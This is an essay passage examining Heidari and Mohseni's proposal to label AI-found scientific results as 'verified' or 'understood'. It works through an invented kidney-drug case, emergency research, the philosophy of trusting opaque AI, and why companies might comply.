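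Researchers can apply this test to their own work, but results, especially those from companies, will still arrive faster than people can study them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose keeping track of which results people understand. They call a finding verified if it has passed a check that its field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. A verified finding becomes understood when people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it.

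The proposal has four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings. Under the labelling rule, a paper that reports a result found by AI must state whether any human can explain why it holds. Under the dependence rule, anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands must say so. The third rule is that funders should pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities should reward it as research. Under the priority rule, researchers should begin with findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what people want from science.

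### A drug that works for unknown reasons

In an invented case, an AI system proposes a drug, KD-14, for chronic kidney disease. In a two-year trial, 12% of the patients who take it develop kidney failure, compared with 18% of those who take a placebo. A second trial gives a similar result. The AI system suggests a mechanism, but nobody has tested it. The label on the trial report might read:

> This finding is verified but not yet understood. In two randomised trials, KD-14 reduced kidney failure over two years in adults with chronic kidney disease, but nobody can yet explain why.

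Doctors could prescribe KD-14 once regulators approved it, as they do lithium, but the dependence rule would affect later papers:

| Later paper | What it would have to declare |
|---|---|
| A chemist designs a similar drug with fewer side effects | She assumes that the part of KD-14 she kept is the part that works, but nobody knows the mechanism |
| A doctor argues for giving KD-14 to children | He assumes that it works the same way in children, and nobody can say whether it does |
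| An economist estimates what KD-14 would save a health service | She relies on the trial results, which nobody can explain |
| A biologist studies kidney cells without using the KD-14 results | Nothing |

The declaration matters most for the chemist. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives a similar example of a model that accurately predicts whether drugs are toxic but does not identify the biochemical cause. Such a model may be little help to someone trying to design a safer drug or explain an unexpected failure. The economist needs only the trial results, so readers learn very little from her declaration. If every paper that mentioned KD-14 carried the same warning, people might stop noticing it. Authors could avoid this by stating whether their argument depends on how the drug works or only that it works.

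Explaining KD-14 would become a priority if millions of people were likely to take it for decades, since a harmful effect might appear long after the trials and be hard to reverse. It would also become a priority if chemists based a dozen other drugs on KD-14, or if a health service considered giving the drug to healthy people as a precaution. Explaining why an AI-designed dye stained cells could wait, because a laboratory could easily go back to its old dye.

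Suppose biologists later find that KD-14 blocks a particular protein. They predict that patients who lack the protein will not benefit, and stored blood samples from the trials confirm this. Once other groups can explain the mechanism and argue about it, the label can change to "understood".

### Research in an emergency

Doctors don't need an exemption from the framework to prescribe KD-14 before anyone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni's "urgent-need track" is for cases where researchers want to skip understanding during the research itself. In a pandemic, for example, they might let AI run the investigation and interpret the data on its own because a faster answer would save many lives.

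The proposal sets four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must make the decision democratically, the researchers must disclose it, and explaining the results later must be a priority. The direction requirement still applies, so people would choose the question and decide who receives any treatment.

These conditions leave two practical problems. A democratic decision could take longer than an emergency allows, so a legislature would probably have to agree on the terms in advance. The word "exceptional" also needs a definition. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so cancer researchers could reasonably claim the exemption permanently.

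### Lives lost to delay

The framework could lead to deaths even if it didn't delay the approval of KD-14, because working out how the drug works would take time from the search for the next one. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, but reply that using what nobody understands also has a drawback, because people become less able to anticipate and correct harm. If some patients on KD-14 developed heart problems, a doctor who knew the mechanism might be able to tell who else was at risk.

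They also argue that, in the extreme, humanity's survival could depend on being able to repair or replace the systems it relies on. That may be true of power grids or AI, but it won't help a funder choose between explaining a kidney drug and looking for a new one. The priority rule is more useful because it lets the funder leave minor findings unexplained.

### Relying on people and relying on machines

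Heidari and Mohseni cite Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* for the objection that science has always relied on trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks relying on AI is different. On the widely accepted view, scientists who cannot check a colleague's work need to trust that colleague, and they can trust only someone they can hold accountable. If nobody understands what a neural network has learned, scientists have no such person to trust about it.

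Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold 2. Biologists need strong evidence that it is reliable for a particular use, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly, but they do not need to trust anyone to understand the whole network. The contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 provided this kind of evidence. *Living with Uncertainty* also disagrees with Koskinen, arguing that people can hold developers responsible for opaque systems and that even entirely human research leaves some uncertainty.

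Duede, who co-wrote the paper comparing neural networks with an inscrutable genius, takes a position between the two. He agrees that scientists can have good evidence that deep learning is reliable, but thinks their grounds for relying on it are new to philosophy.

Ortmann's standard works well for verified findings. The trials showed that KD-14 works, much as the contest showed that AlphaFold does, without anyone having to understand how. But the evidence covers only what the researchers tested, which was two years of treatment in adults. A doctor who wants to treat a child, or to continue treatment for ten years, has to reason beyond the trials, and knowing the mechanism would help. Even someone who accepts Ortmann's argument therefore has a practical reason to want the "understood" label.

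### AI systems as colleagues

Perhaps an AI system could understand KD-14 on people's behalf. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Georgescu argues that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it. A commenter asked why another layer of AI tools couldn't apply the discoveries instead, and what human scientists have that those tools would lack.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if AI systems became full members of the scientific community, what those systems understood would not serve human ends unless people understood it too. This argument does not rest on a list of things that AI can't do. They accept that AI systems might one day become members, since communities have changed their membership rules before, though at present AI systems do not answer to professional norms and have no reputation to lose.

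This is partly true by definition, because Heidari and Mohseni define the aim as human understanding. The more substantial argument is about self-government. An AI system that fully understood KD-14 might give a health ministry excellent advice, but if nobody else understood the drug, the ministry could only accept or reject the advice, not argue with the reasons for it.

Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, address the related question of whether AI can make discoveries without understanding them as a person would. Many philosophers say it can't, because a discoverer needs competence in the field, an awareness of her own limits and broad knowledge. Duede and Friedman reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who almost everyone agrees discovered the first pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. As a doctoral student in 1967, she noticed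 a strange, regular signal from a radio telescope, but she did not learn what it was until later.

Duede and Friedman therefore define a discovery as something that reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one. Their main AI example is the problem of packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 units. One bin has 4 units free, another has 8, and an item of size 3 arrives. A standard rule puts the item in the fuller bin, which leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. Researchers had a language model write new rules as computer code, tested them automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. After about a million rounds, they had a better rule, which packs items tightly but tends to avoid leaving such small gaps.

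Their definition has trouble separating discoveries from lucky accidents. In 1974 Chinese farmers digging a well struck the first fragments of the Terracotta Army, which archaeologists had not known about. Duede and Friedman say this was not a scientific discovery because the farmers exposed the fragments by accident. But it is hard to explain why the model's success was not also an accident without mentioning some ability it had, and Duede and Friedman wanted to leave abilities out. They also exclude calculators because these only speed up work that people could do in principle, but people could arguably have tested a million packing rules in principle too.

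Even if Duede and Friedman are right, the labels still make sense. The packing rule is an AI discovery that people can explain, so it could count as understood. Duede and Friedman also imagine software designing a cure for baldness around an AI-predicted protein structure, without human involvement. If trials showed that the cure worked, it would count only as verified. They also point out that when scientists explain why a discovery matters, others learn where to spend their time and money. If AI systems make discoveries without such explanations, science will need another way to pass on this information, and the labels and the priority rule could provide some of it.

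### Building AI scientists and reforming institutions

Duede also wrote *After Science* (2025) with James Evans. Heidari and Mohseni cite it for the observation that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it, and they treat this as a danger. KD-14 would be a small example. Duede and Friedman cite the same article in a more hopeful passage, where they say that a science shared by people and AI will have to rethink some of its basic concepts.

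Jimenez and colleagues are more enthusiastic about AI scientists, and some of them have built one, a system of cooperating agents called Denario. They report that Denario on its own identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a known mathematical defect. They want such systems to explore far more hypotheses than people could, within institutions redesigned around verification, accountability and safety. They suggest, among other things, that funders support unfashionable methods and that a person explicitly authorise any physical experiment before an AI system starts it.

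Like Heidari and Mohseni, Jimenez and colleagues would leave people to decide which questions matter and what the answers mean, but for different reasons. They think AI is best at exploring possibilities that existing knowledge already contains, while the best human scientists find new ways of seeing a problem. If AI learned to do the same, that argument would weaken, but Heidari and Mohseni's would still hold because they assume from the start that AI is better than human scientists. Jimenez and colleagues also argue that people do science to understand nature, a reason that doesn't depend on AI's limits.

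The two papers also propose different records. Jimenez and colleagues say disclosure of AI use is voluntary and impossible to police, so they suggest that papers could come with a machine-readable history and code that others can rerun. This would help establish whether a finding is verified, but not whether anyone understands it, so a journal could sensibly ask for both the record and the label.

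### Who decides that a finding is understood

Heidari and Mohseni expect colleagues to catch false labels. If researchers claim that people can explain a result, a reviewer can ask for the explanation. That claim is easier to check than a statement about how the researchers used AI, but the proposal leaves open who makes the final decision about a label. The labelling rule requires only that "any human" can explain the result, so a single employee of an AI company would be enough. But the definition of an understood finding requires that people in the field can explain it, so a paper could meet the labelling rule even if nobody in the field could explain its result.

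Honest authors can also misjudge how well they understand a result. Messeri and Crockett warned that people who use AI may believe they understand more than they do. A journal could ask two outside experts to study the result and then answer questions about it without AI, such as why the argument needs a certain assumption and what would change without it. This would be a much better test than the authors' word, but it would take time from experts who already have too many papers to review.

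Two labels are also too few, because understanding comes in degrees, as Heidari and Mohseni say. A more useful label would show what people can explain and who has explained it. For a long proof, it might read, "Two outside experts can explain the overall strategy. Nobody has explained the estimate in section 4."

More detailed labels would also help with results that nobody can fully grasp. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* considers AI systems whose findings are too complex for any person to understand, so people can only accept them as they would an oracle's. Under the present rules, such findings would stay in the verified category permanently. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Botvinick and Gershman urge scientists to gain as much insight as they can even from systems that surpass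 them. A more detailed label could record this partial understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni's own paper shows how little a reader can tell from disclosure alone. Heidari wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. In a long statement, she reports that the wording of the two-part test and of the definition of the aim came from suggestions by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude also drafted the section on the labels from Mohseni's outline. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend every claim without Claude. They very likely can, but someone would have to question them to find out.

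### How to measure the gap

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that the gap between verified and understood findings could indicate how dependent a field is on AI, and that each field could decide how large a gap to accept. They do not say how to calculate the gap. The obvious measure, the share of verified findings that people understand, can fall even when people understand more than before. Suppose that people understand 300 of a field's 400 verified findings, or 75%. If AI then adds 1,600 verified findings and people manage to explain 200 of them, people understand 500 of 2,000 findings, or 25%.

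The result also depends on what counts as one finding. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts but only 372 families of results. The labelling rule applies only to results found by AI, so the labels wouldn't show how much of the older literature people still understand.

A field could get a more useful figure by concentrating on the findings that other work relies on. For example, it could take the 50 results that its recent papers cite most and count those that at least three independent groups can explain. It could repeat the count every five years, because people retire and move to other subjects. Heidari and Mohseni insist that understanding must last, but their four rules do not say when a finding should lose its label. A correct proof would no longer be understood if the last person who could explain it retired without teaching it to anyone.

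### Why a company would comply

Heidari and Mohseni address their rules to researchers and the institutions that train, fund and evaluate them. They admit that AI companies are not bound in the same way and that the rules alone will not be enough. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, gives reasons for pessimism. It argues that restraint in technology works only where people have a substitute, have little to gain by breaking the rules, or need something that a regulator controls, and it finds none of these conditions in AI. Even the safety rules that biologists set for themselves at the Asilomar conference in 1975 were loosened within a decade as competition grew.

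Labelling is easier for a company to accept than restraint, because the company can still publish whatever it likes. It loses little by admitting that nobody can explain a result, and might even advertise this as a sign of how advanced its model is. Paying people to explain the result is a bigger demand. OpenAI has promised money for this purpose but hasn't said how much.

Outsiders have more influence when a company needs their approval. The maker of KD-14 could not sell it without a regulator's permission, so the regulator could require the label and a study of how the drug works. A journal could refuse unlabeled papers. But a company that posts mathematics on its own website needs nobody's permission, so mathematicians might have to add the labels themselves. Lance Fortnow's website has a guide to OpenAI's manuscripts that already puts a badge on results with a Lean proof. The guide's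 editors could add a second badge for results that a mathematician from outside the company has explained in a public seminar.
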